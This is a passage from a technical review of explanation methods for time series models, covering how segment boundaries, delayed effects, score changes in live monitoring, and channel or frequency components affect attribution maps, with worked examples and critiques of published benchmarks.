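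In Huang and colleagues' ECG example, equal windows cut through the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, while the shapelet segments enclose it. ShapeX can measure how much the network uses the patterns in its segments, but the shapelets come from the labelled data, and the network may have learned something else. If the network relies on a slow drift between heartbeats that matches no shapelet, the drift gets no score.

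InteDisUX, a method by Tran and colleagues, uses the model itself to choose the segment boundaries. It starts with many short, equal segments and scores each by summing its integrated gradients. It then calculates two gains for each possible merge of neighbouring segments. The discrimination gain is the increase in the average distance between the shapes of consecutive segments. The faithfulness gain is the increase in how far the model's confidence in the true class falls when the top-ranked segment is reversed in time. Among the merges where neither gain is negative, InteDisUX chooses the one with the highest discrimination gain, and it repeats this until no such merge remains.

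Averaged over five types of network, the method scored higher than LIMESegment for faithfulness on all 12 data sets in the paper. On ECG recordings, it scored 0.67 and LIMESegment scored 0.18. The method was also more stable under noise on eight of the 12 data sets. The faithfulness result is weak evidence, though, because the test measures the same drop in confidence that guided the merging. Merging can also raise this score by making the top segment longer, because reversing a longer segment alters more of the series.

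Two of the paper's other comparisons avoid this circularity, and in them the scoring method affected faithfulness more than the segment boundaries did. When Tran and colleagues kept LIMESegment's segments and replaced only its scoring with integrated gradients, faithfulness improved on 11 of the 12 data sets. When they then kept integrated gradients and chose the segments by discrimination gain alone, faithfulness improved on only six, no better than chance, although stability improved on 11.

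Dynamic WindowSHAP had already split windows according to the model's response to them when Tran and colleagues described their work as the first to use information from the model to improve the segments. *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* also combines segmentation with a search for the smallest set of critical features, and uses a generative model to keep the altered series realistic.

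### Comparing eight segmentations

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, tested whether seven other segmentations, including ClaSP, binary and bottom-up segmentation, and LIMESegment's method, give better explanations than equal windows. They estimated Shapley values for four classifiers on five data sets, which covered hand gestures, eye movements, the brightness of stars and a weightlifting exercise. They judged the explanations with two measures, InterpretTime and AUC Difference, which both alter steps in order of their scores and track the model's output.

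For most combinations of data set and classifier, the segmentation method made almost no difference. Equal windows did as well as or better than most of the alternatives, some of which take much longer to compute. Papadeas and colleagues explain that the other methods often produced segments of similar lengths. The experiment shows that these methods are often not worth their computing time, but it is a weaker test of whether it matters where the boundaries fall. None of the eight methods uses the model's responses to place boundaries, so the result doesn't cover InteDisUX. It also doesn't cover ShapeX's learned patterns.

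The clearest exception was ResNet, a convolutional network, on the star data, where the best segmentation depended on how the test altered the series. Three of the methods cut these series into both very long and very short segments. These three scored below the others when InterpretTime replaced steps with random noise and the Shapley calculation used zeros as its filler, but above them when InterpretTime used the overall mean instead of noise. AUC Difference, which replaces steps with values from another class, gave most of the segmentations similar scores.

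The measures also gave conflicting results on how to fill missing segments. For MiniRocket, a classifier that feeds the results of many small filters into a linear model, the average training series scored better on AUC Difference for one of the gesture data sets, while zeros scored better on InterpretTime. In one case that Papadeas and colleagues traced, the classifier's accuracy fell slightly and then rose again as InterpretTime corrupted more of the series, although the measure relies on accuracy continuing to fall. They suspect this happened because they had left out a step of InterpretTime's original procedure, which adds noise during training to prepare the model for altered inputs. They omitted it because it had reduced the accuracy of the classifiers that are not neural networks.

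### How many segments

Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method of cutting. Their published results don't compare different numbers of segments, so they don't test this directly. Skandali's master's thesis, *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification* (2026), makes that comparison for one type of classifier.

For LIMESegment, Skandali reversed the top-ranked segment and measured the change in the model's confidence. On the Coffee data set, that change shrank from 0.20 with three change points to 0.001 with 15. Part of this drop is automatic, because more change points make the top segment shorter, so reversing it alters less of the series. Chinatown is the extreme case because its series have only 24 steps. With 15 change points, its average segment is one and a half steps long, and reversing a one-step segment changes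 nothing. The change in confidence there was 0.004.

Skandali's results for TSHAP are easier to interpret, because that test always replaces the top-ranked 10 percent of the steps with zeros, whatever the window length. The table shows the scores for four data sets, where higher is better:

| Data set | Window 1% of series | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
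| ECG200 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GunPointMaleVersusFemale | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Strawberry | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The shortest window worked best on one data set and the longest on another, so no default length is reliable across data sets. The choice of segments can also change what a reader would conclude. On two data sets, changing the number of change points gave LIMESegment top segments with no time steps in common.

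Skandali's remedy is a change-point method that chooses the number of segments by penalizing each extra one. The user no longer has to pick the number, but someone still has to set the penalty. InteDisUX also adapts the number of segments to each series, but it must be told how many short segments to start with. Tran and colleagues found that raising this starting number increased faithfulness and usually reduced stability.

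The results in *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) are more reassuring. The method's players cover groups of related channels as well as stretches of time. On one data set, its scores were not very sensitive to the minimum segment length. Its maps also changed less than KernelSHAP's when the background series changed. Any coarse map would have some of that stability, because it has fewer separate scores that can vary.

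### Dividing a segment's score by its length

Most tests of an explanation need a score for every step, so a segment's score has to be divided among its steps. Suppose a six-hour segment has a Shapley value of 0.6 and a one-hour segment has 0.3. Copying each segment's value to all of its hours gives the long segment a total of 3.6 and ranks its hours first. Dividing each value by the segment's length gives the long segment's hours 0.1 each, so the single hour ranks first with 0.3, and the total for both segments remains 0.9.

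Papadeas and colleagues found that dividing each segment's score by its length improved results in the vast majority of cases. The gains were largest when segments varied in length. Windows of equal length were practically unaffected, since dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Nayebi and colleagues had published the same formula in 2023, although Papadeas and colleagues present the technique as new.

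The improvement makes sense for tests that alter a fixed number of steps, because such tests reward high credit per step. A doctor may care more about a segment's total credit. In the example, the six-hour segment contributed twice as much to the prediction as the single hour, but dividing its credit among six hours makes each one look much paler on a heat map. Printing the segment's total next to it can avoid this confusion.

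### When a boundary cuts a pattern

Well-placed boundaries keep credit on the relevant steps. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a six-step pattern is intact and 0 otherwise, and the windows are ten steps long. If the pattern lies inside one window, each of the ten steps gets 0.1. If a boundary cuts the pattern, two windows share the credit and each of their 20 steps gets 0.05, although 14 of them are irrelevant. If a segment fits the pattern exactly, each of the six steps gets about 0.17 and the rest get nothing.

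Le Nguyen and Ifrim measured this spreading on artificial series of 200 steps, each flat except for two stretches of sine wave. They wrote a simple program, rather than training a network, to count the cycles in each stretch and classify the series by the total frequency, so they knew which steps were relevant. When computing precision, they counted a highlighted step as correct only if it was relevant and its score had the correct sign.

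| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal windows (Stationary WindowSHAP) | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Sliding window (TSHAP) | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Joined regions (TSHAP) | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| LIMESegment | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Sliding the window found nearly all the relevant steps but also highlighted many of their neighbours. A second version of TSHAP keeps the windows whose scores exceed a tenth of the largest, joins adjacent ones and scores each joined region as one segment. Using the model's responses to find the edges in this way nearly doubled the precision. LIMESegment did worse than random scores despite its elaborate segmentation.

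The order changed on five real data sets. The sliding window had the best average faithfulness score (0.21), LIMESegment came second (0.20), and the joined regions scored lower than both (0.18). The artificial series, with clear signals on a flat background, suited joined regions unusually well. The two tests also measure different things. The test on real data altered only the top-ranked tenth of the steps, so a map that shades too many steps is not penalized as long as the best ones rank first, even though a person looking at the map would see all the extra shading.

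There is little evidence from user studies on whether people understand one kind of segment better than another. Tran and colleagues tested InteDisUX on data sets and networks, not on users, although its full name includes "user-centric". Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants to predict a classifier's output with the help of an explanation. The explanations were typical example series and rules that a language model had written from them. The rules helped when the difference between classes was clear and confined to one part of the series, but helped little when they had to describe several trends. *XAI for Time Series Classification* (2024) used the same kind of task, also with example series as explanations.

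Neither study compared segmentations, though the same task could be used to do so. One group of participants could see predictions explained with equal windows, and another could see the same predictions explained with fitted segments. Researchers could then count how often each group predicted the model's output correctly. The result may differ between tasks, since Håvardstun (2025), drawing on a survey of segmentation methods, notes that the best number of segments depends on the patterns in the data and the purpose of the analysis. An engineer looking for a faulty sensor reading may need single steps, while a doctor reviewing a night in intensive care may prefer a few episodes.

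## Delayed effects, forecast horizons and live monitoring

A hospital warning system updates its prediction every few minutes, so each reading feeds into many predictions. A high lactate reading at 10:00 may have no effect on the 10:05 prediction but trigger an alarm at 11:00. Because a reading's importance can differ between predictions, its score needs two time indices, one for the reading and one for the prediction being explained. For one channel, such as lactate, the scores form a table with a row for each reading and a column for each prediction.

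### FIT: what the newest readings explain

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, proposed a method called FIT (Feature Importance in Time) for models that output a new probability at every step. It explains why the prediction changed when the latest readings arrived. If S is a set of channels and x(S,t) their new readings at step t, the score is

I(S,t) = KL( p(y | X(0:t)) ‖ p(y | X(0:t−1)) ) − KL( p(y | X(0:t)) ‖ p(y | X(0:t−1), x(S,t)) )

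X(0:t) is everything recorded up to step t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term is the whole shift from the previous prediction to the new one, and the second is the part of that shift that remains unexplained if only the readings in S have arrived.

To compute the second term, FIT fills in the new readings of the other channels. It trains a recurrent network, the conditional generator, to predict the distribution of the next readings from the past. FIT then conditions this distribution on the new readings in S, draws several samples and averages the model's predictions over them.

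Suppose the new readings raise a patient's predicted risk of death from 0.1 to 0.5, a shift of 0.51. If the new lactate value alone would give a risk of 0.4, only 0.02 of the shift is unexplained, and lactate scores 0.49. If the new heart rate alone would leave the risk at 0.1, it scores 0. A temperature reading that alone would lower the risk to 0.05 leaves 0.83 unexplained and scores −0.32. A negative score means that the reading alone moves the prediction further from its new value, not necessarily that it lowers the risk. If the new readings had together lowered the risk, a reading that alone would raise it could score below zero.

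Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on artificial series in which a hidden state decides which channel determines the label. FIT ranked a relevant cell above an irrelevant one 80 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for integrated gradients, the next best method. But they counted a cell as relevant only when the state changed. Crabbé and van der Schaar, who tested Dynamask on the same kind of data, counted the deciding channel as relevant at every step. A map that marks this channel as important at every step would do well on their test and badly on Tonekaboni and colleagues' test. Crabbé and van der Schaar's definition suits a reader who wants to know what a prediction depends on, while Tonekaboni and colleagues' suits one who wants to know what changed it.

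FIT's clinical results were mixed. For a mortality model, removing the 50 top-ranked readings per patient lowered the AUROC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk, by 0.133 with FIT and by 0.095 with the next best method. That test covered only patients whose risk had changed sharply, the cases that suit FIT best. For a model that predicts treatments such as ventilation, the drop was 0.050 with FIT and 0.068 with integrated gradients.

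FIT scores a reading only for the prediction at the same step, so it can't handle delays. If a spike in one channel triggers an alarm ten minutes later, the prediction doesn't change when the spike arrives, so the spike scores zero. When the alarm sounds, the spike is part of the history, so any one new reading is enough to reproduce the new prediction. Every channel therefore gets the full score at that step, ten minutes after the spike. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that delayed effects are outside the method's scope.

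### WinIT: effects on later predictions

WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) fills in more of the table. For a reading at step a and a prediction at a later step b, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, define the score as

I(S,a,b) = i(S; a to b) − i(S; a+1 to b)

where i(S; a to b) is the size of the change in the prediction at b when a generator replaces all of the channel's readings from a to b. The generator uses only data from before the gap. For a prediction at step a itself, the score is just the first term.

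The subtraction handles signals that persist. Suppose a patient's heart rate jumps from 80 to 120 at 10:00 and stays there. Removing the 10:00 reading alone hardly changes the predicted risk, because the later readings still show 120. If WinIT removes everything from 10:00 onwards, the generator fills in values of about 80 and the predicted risk changes. If it removes everything from 10:01 onwards, the generator fills in values near 120 and the risk hardly changes. WinIT assigns the difference between these two changes to the 10:00 reading, which therefore gets almost the whole effect. This shows a doctor when the heart rate changed, although, as with preservation masks, the model may also use the readings left blank.

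The generator fills a gap without using the values recorded in the other channels during that time, so it could produce a diastolic blood pressure higher than the systolic pressure recorded at the same moment.

WinIT gives each reading one score by averaging I(S,a,b) over a window of N predictions, starting with the one at step a. In the example of the spike at 10:00, readings come every five minutes, and the alarm sounds at 10:10 and stays on. The spike's effect on the alarm probability is 0 at 10:00 and 10:05, and 1 at 10:10 and 10:15, so its score is 0 with N = 2 and 0.5 with N = 4. Averaging also dilutes brief effects, since a reading that affects only one of the ten predictions in a window gets a tenth of the score it has for that prediction.

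Leung and colleagues tested WinIT on artificial series whose label changes two steps after a spike. WinIT's average precision was 0.996, where 1 is perfect, but it needed a window of at least three predictions to reach this level. FIT scored 0.002, down from 0.803 when there was no delay. DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, scored 0.883, so a method doesn't have to be designed for delays to detect them.

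On a mortality model, removing the 50 readings that WinIT ranked highest lowered the AUROC by 0.099, compared with 0.082 for Dynamask, 0.073 for FIT and 0.020 for integrated gradients. For each reading removed, the test also replaced every later reading in the same channel, which favours methods that highlight early readings. WinIT stayed ahead under two other removal rules that Leung and colleagues designed to reduce this bias. These results predate most of the methods below. In a later test with correlated steps, WinIT and FIT both missed a real dependence.

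### Lag-by-horizon maps

For a forecasting model, the first time index is usually the lag, or how far back the input lies, and the second is the forecast horizon, or how far ahead the explained value lies. A lag-by-horizon map could show, for example, that an electricity demand model relies on the last hour to predict the next hour and on yesterday evening to predict tomorrow evening. Shapley methods can produce such a map with little extra computation, because each run of the model returns the whole forecast.

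TempShap, published in October 2026, computes a Shapley value for every input cell and every forecast step. Zhao and colleagues tested it on weather, electrical-transformer and exchange-rate data, with 24 past steps, 24 future steps and three types of forecaster. They first planted signals in artificial series, at steps 8 to 11 in one channel and 16 to 19 in another. The average positions of the credit were 9.7 and 17.0, close to the signals' midpoints of 9.5 and 17.5. On the real data, most profiles over the input steps were nearly flat. Their average positions ranged from 11.4 to 14.3, compared with 11.5 for a completely flat profile.

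One of these profiles averages the size of the scores over all forecast steps, and the other averages it over all input steps, so neither shows lag and horizon together. If the latest reading drove the first forecast step and the oldest reading drove the last, both profiles could look flat. The full set of scores would show the pattern, so a user should check it before concluding that timing doesn't matter.

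TempShap divides up the squared error, so it can explain a forecast only once the true outcome is known. Dividing up the forecast itself would remove that requirement. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the average positions moved by at most 0.3 steps, so a live version might give similar timing.

The evidence that TempShap ranks cells well depends on which values replace deleted cells. A test compared it with PAX-TS, which alters inputs locally without considering coalitions, by deleting cells in order of each method's scores. TempShap's ranking did better in 24 of 27 runs when the replacements were training means, which TempShap also uses to compute its scores. It did better in only 3 of 27 when the replacements depended on the remaining cells.

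SHAPformer, a transformer that Hertel and colleagues trained to forecast from incomplete inputs, provides separate Shapley values for each of the 168 hours of the coming week. Its inputs form 13 groups, one for each of the past seven days of demand and one for each of six other variables, such as temperature. This makes 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of groups, few enough to calculate the values exactly in 0.6 seconds. A standard sampling method took about eight minutes to explain an ordinary transformer. In one December forecast, cold weather raised the predicted demand early in the week and milder weather lowered it in the last two days. A single temperature score for the whole week could have hidden both effects. But each past day of demand has only one score per forecast hour, so the scores can't separate the effect of yesterday morning from that of yesterday evening.

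Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, avoid altering the input and look at how the network's internal state changes over time. The method, published in August 2026, works as follows:

1. Slide the input window along the series and record the vector Z that the network computes for each position.
2. Measure how far this vector moves at each step: m(τ) = ‖Z(τ+1) − Z(τ)‖.
3. For lag j and horizon h, add up the latest j movements, with less weight on older ones: S(j,h) = Σ m(t−1−a) · exp(−a/s(h)), for a from 0 to j − 1.
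4. For each horizon, rescale the results so that they are positive and sum to 1 over all lags.

The horizon affects the map only through s(h), a number that Li and colleagues set to increase with the horizon. The differences between the map's columns therefore come from this choice, and the method does not measure how the network's use of the past differs between forecast steps.

The formula also ranks the lags in the same order, apart from ties, for every series and every network, because every movement is zero or positive and so S(j,h) never falls as j increases. The network affects only the contrast between lags. If j counts back from the present, the oldest lag always ranks highest. The paper's example map highlights recent lags instead, so the software may number them in the opposite direction, but the order would still be fixed.

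Li and colleagues tested one pretrained forecaster, MOMENT, on four data sets and call their results preliminary. Their main test replaced the top-ranked lags with the mean and counted the forecast steps that changed clearly more than under control replacements. On weather data, 96 percent of steps passed with their method, compared with 65 percent for TimeSHAP. On epidemiological data, 67 percent passed, compared with 76 percent for integrated gradients. They didn't compare their method with a rule that ranks recent lags first. If their software also puts recent lags first, that rule would produce the same ranking, and the scores would be little evidence that examining the network's internal state helps.

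### Subtracting two heat maps

Someone watching a live score often wants to know why it has just changed. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sepsis risk of 50 percent is good news if it was 90 percent an hour ago and bad news if it was 10 percent. Subtracting the old heat map from the new one can give a misleading explanation of the change when the model uses a sliding window.

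Heat maps usually label each step by its position in the window, meaning its distance from the prediction. *DynSurvX* (2026), for example, computes Shapley values for intervals of a patient's record defined relative to the moment of prediction. When the window moves forward one step, each reading moves back one position. Subtracting one heat map from the next, position by position, therefore compares different readings.

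Suppose a model adds up the last four readings, so each reading's credit is its own value. One minute later, the window drops the 10:00 reading and gains the one from 10:04:

| Time of reading | 10:00 | 10:01 | 10:02 | 10:03 | 10:04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in the 10:03 score of 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | not in window |
| Credit in the 10:04 score of 6 | not in window | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Change, matched by clock time | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

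If we matched contributions by position, the changes would be −2, +5, −5 and +1. These also add up to −1, the true change in the score, so a completeness check wouldn't catch the mistake. The two largest changes, +5 and −5, come entirely from the 10:02 reading, whose contribution didn't change.

Kim and colleagues prove that matching by clock time works for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients, if both maps use the same baseline. The change in the score then equals the credit of the new readings, plus the change in credit of the readings in both windows, minus the old credit of the readings that dropped out. In the table, these parts are 1, 0 and 2. Delayed effects appear in the middle part. If a patient's risk rises although no new measurement has arrived, the rise may be due to an earlier reading that has gained influence within the model.

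For other methods, subtraction can fail even with the right alignment. A mask entry near 1 marks a reading as important but doesn't measure its effect, so if Dynamask gives a reading a value of 1 in both maps, the difference is zero no matter how much the reading's effect has grown. Kim and colleagues instead define a function over all the readings in either window, g = f(new window) − f(old window), and explain g directly. Each reading then appears once, and altering it changes both windows. In their test, the 50 readings that Dynamask ranked highest accounted for 84 times as much change in g with this approach as with subtraction (0.01172 against 0.00014).

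### SWING

Kim and colleagues also developed a version of integrated gradients for score changes, called SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients). Its baselines are real windows from the recent past instead of zeros. To explain the change from time T1 to time T2, it works as follows:

1. Take two baselines, the windows that end one step before T1 and one step before T2.
2. From each baseline, integrate the gradient along a path to the T1 window and along another to the T2 window. Each path passes through the real windows in between.
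3. Average the two maps for T2, average the two for T1, and subtract the second average from the first, matching readings by clock time.

Each baseline's output is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the credits add up to the change in the score. The paths stay closer to real data than a path that scales the series toward zero. *DeltaSHAP*, an earlier method from the same group, applies Shapley values to changes between consecutive predictions.

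Using earlier windows as baselines changes what the credits mean. If the 09:59 reading was 0, SWING's formula gives the five readings in the table credits of −1, 0, +1.5, 0 and −1.5. The new reading of 1 gets a negative credit because SWING compares it with the readings in the last position of the two baselines, 5 and 0, which average 2.5. The 10:02 reading added 5 to both scores but gets only +1.5, because it is in a different position in each window and SWING compares it with different earlier readings. Although the credits add up correctly, they would mislead an operator who took them for each reading's effect on the total.

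Kim and colleagues compared SWING with 14 older methods on a model that predicts death within 24 hours. They removed the 50 top-ranked readings one at a time and added up the resulting changes in g. In thousandths, the total was 23.9 for SWING, 19.6 for WinIT, 13.4 for integrated gradients and 3.4 for FIT. They replaced each removed reading with an earlier value from the same channel because this produced more realistic series than zeros or averages. SWING makes a similar comparison with the recent past, so this choice may have helped it.

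SWING did not do better in a test with a different filler. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) tested their own implementation on simulated temperature readings from a data centre. They set the top-ranked readings to the training average in both windows and measured how much the score change shrank. On average, it shrank by 0.024 with integrated gradients and by 0.026 with KernelSHAP, but grew by 0.015 with SWING. The test used only 50 windows from one trained network. Still, the two tests give no general reason to prefer SWING to subtracting two correctly aligned maps from integrated gradients.

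### When to compute a new explanation

AdaptiveDeltaXAI, published in November 2026, is a scheduler for SWING, not a new attribution method. Computing a new map for every score takes a lot of compute, so the scheduler does it only when the score departs unusually far from its running average, the inputs start changing at an unusual rate, or the current map has been shown for 60 steps. Otherwise it shows the last map, faded according to age and labelled as old. Because that map explains an earlier change in the score, its credits may not add up to the latest change.

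On a simulated 48-hour stream with a reading every ten seconds, the scheduler computed a new map for 8 percent of the temperature scores and 5 percent of the power scores. In a shorter timing test, where it refreshed 17 percent of the maps, the average computing time per score fell from 63 to 10 milliseconds. To check whether the new maps came at useful moments, Rajkumar and colleagues tested a simplified version on a public set of server measurements. It produced at least one new map during 75 percent of the anomalies, compared with 53 percent when the same number of maps were computed at regular intervals.

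The scheduler can miss a change in the reasons for a score when the score stays level. If one sensor starts to raise the anomaly score while another lowers it by the same amount, and the inputs drift slowly enough, nothing triggers a new map. An engineer could then see an explanation up to ten minutes old that highlights neither sensor.

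## Evidence carried by channels, frequencies and trends

A high score at 10:00 is of limited use to a doctor who can't tell whether it refers to heart rate or lactate. Gradient and masking methods give each channel its own score, but those scores can identify the right moment and the wrong channels. Other evidence, such as a fast rhythm, a slow rise or an unusually steady trace, is spread across many readings, and scoring each reading separately can hide it.

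### Right step, wrong channel

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, planted signals in 70 artificial data sets. Each series had 50 channels and 50 steps. In most of the data sets, as in their earlier work on vanishing saliency, the signal was a block of raised or lowered cells, which could be large or small, fixed or moving. They trained LSTMs, transformers and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), whose filters span all the channels at once. They then applied ten attribution methods to the models that classified more than 95 percent of the series correctly.

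The attribution methods often found the right time steps, but within those steps they marked nearly every channel, regardless of its values. Their recall for channels was therefore high and their precision very low. The type of network affected the maps more than the attribution method did, and in many cases the maps were little better than random scores.

The layout of the input also mattered. Ismail and colleagues gave the same matrix to an image-style network, whose filters cover small patches of cells, and its maps separated the informative channels from the rest. The TCN's maps did the same when the team reshaped the channels into a single series. They concluded that attribution fails when time and channels are mixed, but called the exact mechanism an open question. The networks may be partly at fault, because a TCN filter adds up all 50 channels at each step and the network may therefore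 respond to noise in the uninformative ones. A map that marks those channels would then be accurate.

These results are six years old and cover only gradients, simple masking and sampled Shapley values. Some of the same methods did better in later tests. For example, integrated gradients had high precision in Enguehard's rerun of the hidden-state test, though the series in that test have three channels rather than 50.

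### Temporal saliency rescaling

Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy that scores steps and channels separately. It works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute an ordinary map of the series.
2. Set all the channels at one step to zero, compute the map again and add up the absolute changes over all cells. The total is the step's time score. Repeat this for every step.
3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one channel to zero, recompute the map and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the channel score.
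4. Multiply the two scores to get the final score of the cell.

With plain gradients on a TCN, rescaling raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.33 to 0.40 for a fixed block and from 0.23 to 0.34 for a moving one. These gains are modest on a scale that ends at 1, and they require a lot of computation. A single series needs 2,550 extra maps if no step falls below the threshold.

The published algorithm is also ambiguous. The text describes masking a channel at one step, but the formula sets the channel to zero throughout the series, which gives it the same score at every step. Suppose heart rate matters only in hour 1 and lactate only in hour 2. Both hours and both channels then score high, so the product of the hour and channel scores is high in four cells instead of two. A benchmark built mostly from rectangular blocks would not expose this fault.

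*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) adapted the idea to forecasting. The method records changes in the prediction instead of changes in a map, which makes it much faster. It replaces all the channels at one step with random values and measures how far the forecast moves, then does the same for each cell alone. It then multiplies the two results. Islam and Fox compared it with ten other methods on five recent networks, one of them built on a pretrained language model. The networks forecast 24 hours of electricity use or road traffic from the previous 96 hours.

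WinTSR had the best average rank on both data sets. The original rescaling method ranked fourth and third, and was too slow to run on the largest model. Plain occlusion of single cells ranked second on both, so rescaling by time accounts for only part of WinTSR's performance. Like occlusion, WinTSR handles redundant steps poorly. Such a step gets a time score near zero, and multiplying by that score brings the scores of all channels at that step close to zero.

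### Evidence that no single step contains

Suppose that series in class A complete five cycles of a sine wave in 100 readings and series in class B complete eight. The waves have the same height and random starting points. Any single reading is then equally likely to have a given value in either class, so no reading separates them. A network could still tell them apart by measuring the power of the five-cycle wave:

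P = (Σ x(t)·cos ωt)² + (Σ x(t)·sin ωt)²

where ω is the frequency of that wave. For a series in class A, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each step a credit proportional to x(t)². The credits add up exactly to P, so the map is a correct account of this function. But it has ten dark bands, one at each crest and trough, and a viewer could easily conclude that the model looks for extreme readings. On a longer recording the bands merge into an even wash. Occlusion produces the same pattern very faintly, because setting one crest to zero lowers P by only about 4 percent.

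Level, slope and variance cause similar trouble. The table shows the credits from integrated gradients for three simple models:

| The model measures | Readings | Baseline | Output | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 100 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Variance | 98, 102, 98, 102 | 100 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Slope per step | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 0 | 10 | −16, −9, 0, 11, 24 |
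| Slope per step | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 100 | 10 | 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 |

The model that responds to level (how high the trace is) and the one that responds to variance (how unsteady it is) both produce a flat map. For the slope, whether the reading of 80 seems to count for or against the rise depends on which of the two baselines is used.

A model can also rely on the absence of an event. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč et al., 2020) explains a classifier of arm movements that recognises the drawing of a gun mostly by the absence of a dip where the actor lowered their arm. The heat map shades a stretch with no visible event, and only someone who knows the other class can tell what is missing. The score also depends on the values used to replace that stretch. Replacing it with flat values changes very little, while replacing it with the same stretch from a series of the other class inserts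 the dip. A flat line also cannot serve as the featureless baseline that most methods need, as Rezaei and Liu (2024) note in *Explanation Space*, because this classifier uses flatness as a feature.

### Signals planted in frequency, phase and amplitude

*What about the Latent Space?* (2023) tested step maps on evidence of this kind. It defines a latent feature as a property that shapes the whole series without being any one of its values. In four of its ten experiments, the label depended on a short pattern placed at the start, middle or end of the series, or at a random position. In the other six, the label depended on the frequency, phase (how far the wave is shifted in time) or amplitude of a sine wave, alone or mixed with others.

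The convolutional networks learned all three latent features with at least 96 percent accuracy. The plain LSTM reached only 52 percent on phase, close to guessing, so a poor map from it would not show that the attribution method had failed. But integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP did not produce interpretable maps when the signal was latent, even for networks that had clearly learned it. *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-Based Fault Detection* had reported a similar problem on artificial sine data, where every method it tried was only partly successful at highlighting what distinguished the classes.

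Counterfactual examples did better. Native Guide, which finds a similar series from the other class and draws it over the original, made differences in amplitude and phase visible. The paper therefore recommends looking at several heat maps first. If they highlight a single segment, the model has probably learned a short pattern, and if they make no sense, a counterfactual may help.

An earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, suggested that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT could handle latent features if redesigned. The sine calculation above supports this, because its credits add up to the right total and the only problem is that the map shows them in unhelpful units.

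### Scoring components instead of steps

Changing the units takes little work when a reversible transform connects the steps to something more meaningful. The Fourier transform, for example, rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The procedure is as follows:

1. Transform the series into components.
2. Attach the reverse transform to the front of the network. The extended network takes components as its input, maps them back to the series and makes the same prediction as before.
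3. Apply an ordinary attribution method to the components.

In the slope example, an analyst could split the five readings into a level, a slope and a remainder without retraining the model. The slope would then get the full credit of 10 and the level would get none, with either baseline.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, combined this idea with layer-wise relevance propagation. That method passes the prediction backwards through the network, and each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. At the Fourier layer, the relevance of wave k is

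R(k) = Σ R(t) · w(k,t) / x(t)

where the sum runs over all steps and w(k,t) is the value of wave k at step t. If a reading of 10 consists of 6 from a slow wave and 4 from a fast one, and the step has a relevance of 0.5, the slow wave gets 0.3 and the fast one 0.2. The total stays the same.

Taking the Fourier transform of a finished heat map doesn't give this result. In the sine example, the credits follow the squared wave, which peaks twice per cycle, so the map's transform would show ten cycles instead of five.

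Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to recognise which of four frequencies were present in series of 2,560 steps. Relevance was spread almost evenly over the time steps, but in the frequency map, 94 percent of the positive relevance fell on the frequencies that defined the label, or 80 percent when the series were noisy. They also divided the series into windows and scored each frequency in each window. The share was 80 percent with windows half as long as the series, but 36 percent with windows a tenth as long, because a short window can't separate neighbouring frequencies.

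They then used the method to look for models that were right for the wrong reasons. They added noise to recordings of the spoken digit zero, and the classifier trained with these recordings labelled 98 percent of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. The frequency map put the relevance below 50 hertz, where the noise was. The time map differed from a normal classifier's mainly in the silences before and after the word. This difference might have made a careful viewer suspicious but would not have identified the cause.

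Their other case is less clear. A classifier sorted heartbeats into five types with 95.3 percent accuracy, and its time map for a normal beat highlighted the sharp QRS spike. The frequency map gave the highest relevance to frequency zero, the average level of the trace, in 44.3 percent of the test beats. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the model relies on this average instead of on what cardiologists look at. But the method compares each component with zero, so the average can receive high relevance because the trace lies well above zero. They had also padded each beat to a fixed length, so the average may partly reflect how long the beat lasted, which cardiologists do consider.

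The approach also works with components other than frequencies. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends integrated gradients to any smooth, reversible transform while preserving completeness. It attributes a seizure detector's predictions to independent components, which are separate sources mixed together in the recorded channels, and a pretrained forecaster's predictions to trend and seasonal components. *CENDRe* (2026) inserts a Fourier transform in the same way to find the frequencies at which a network's learned concept appears.

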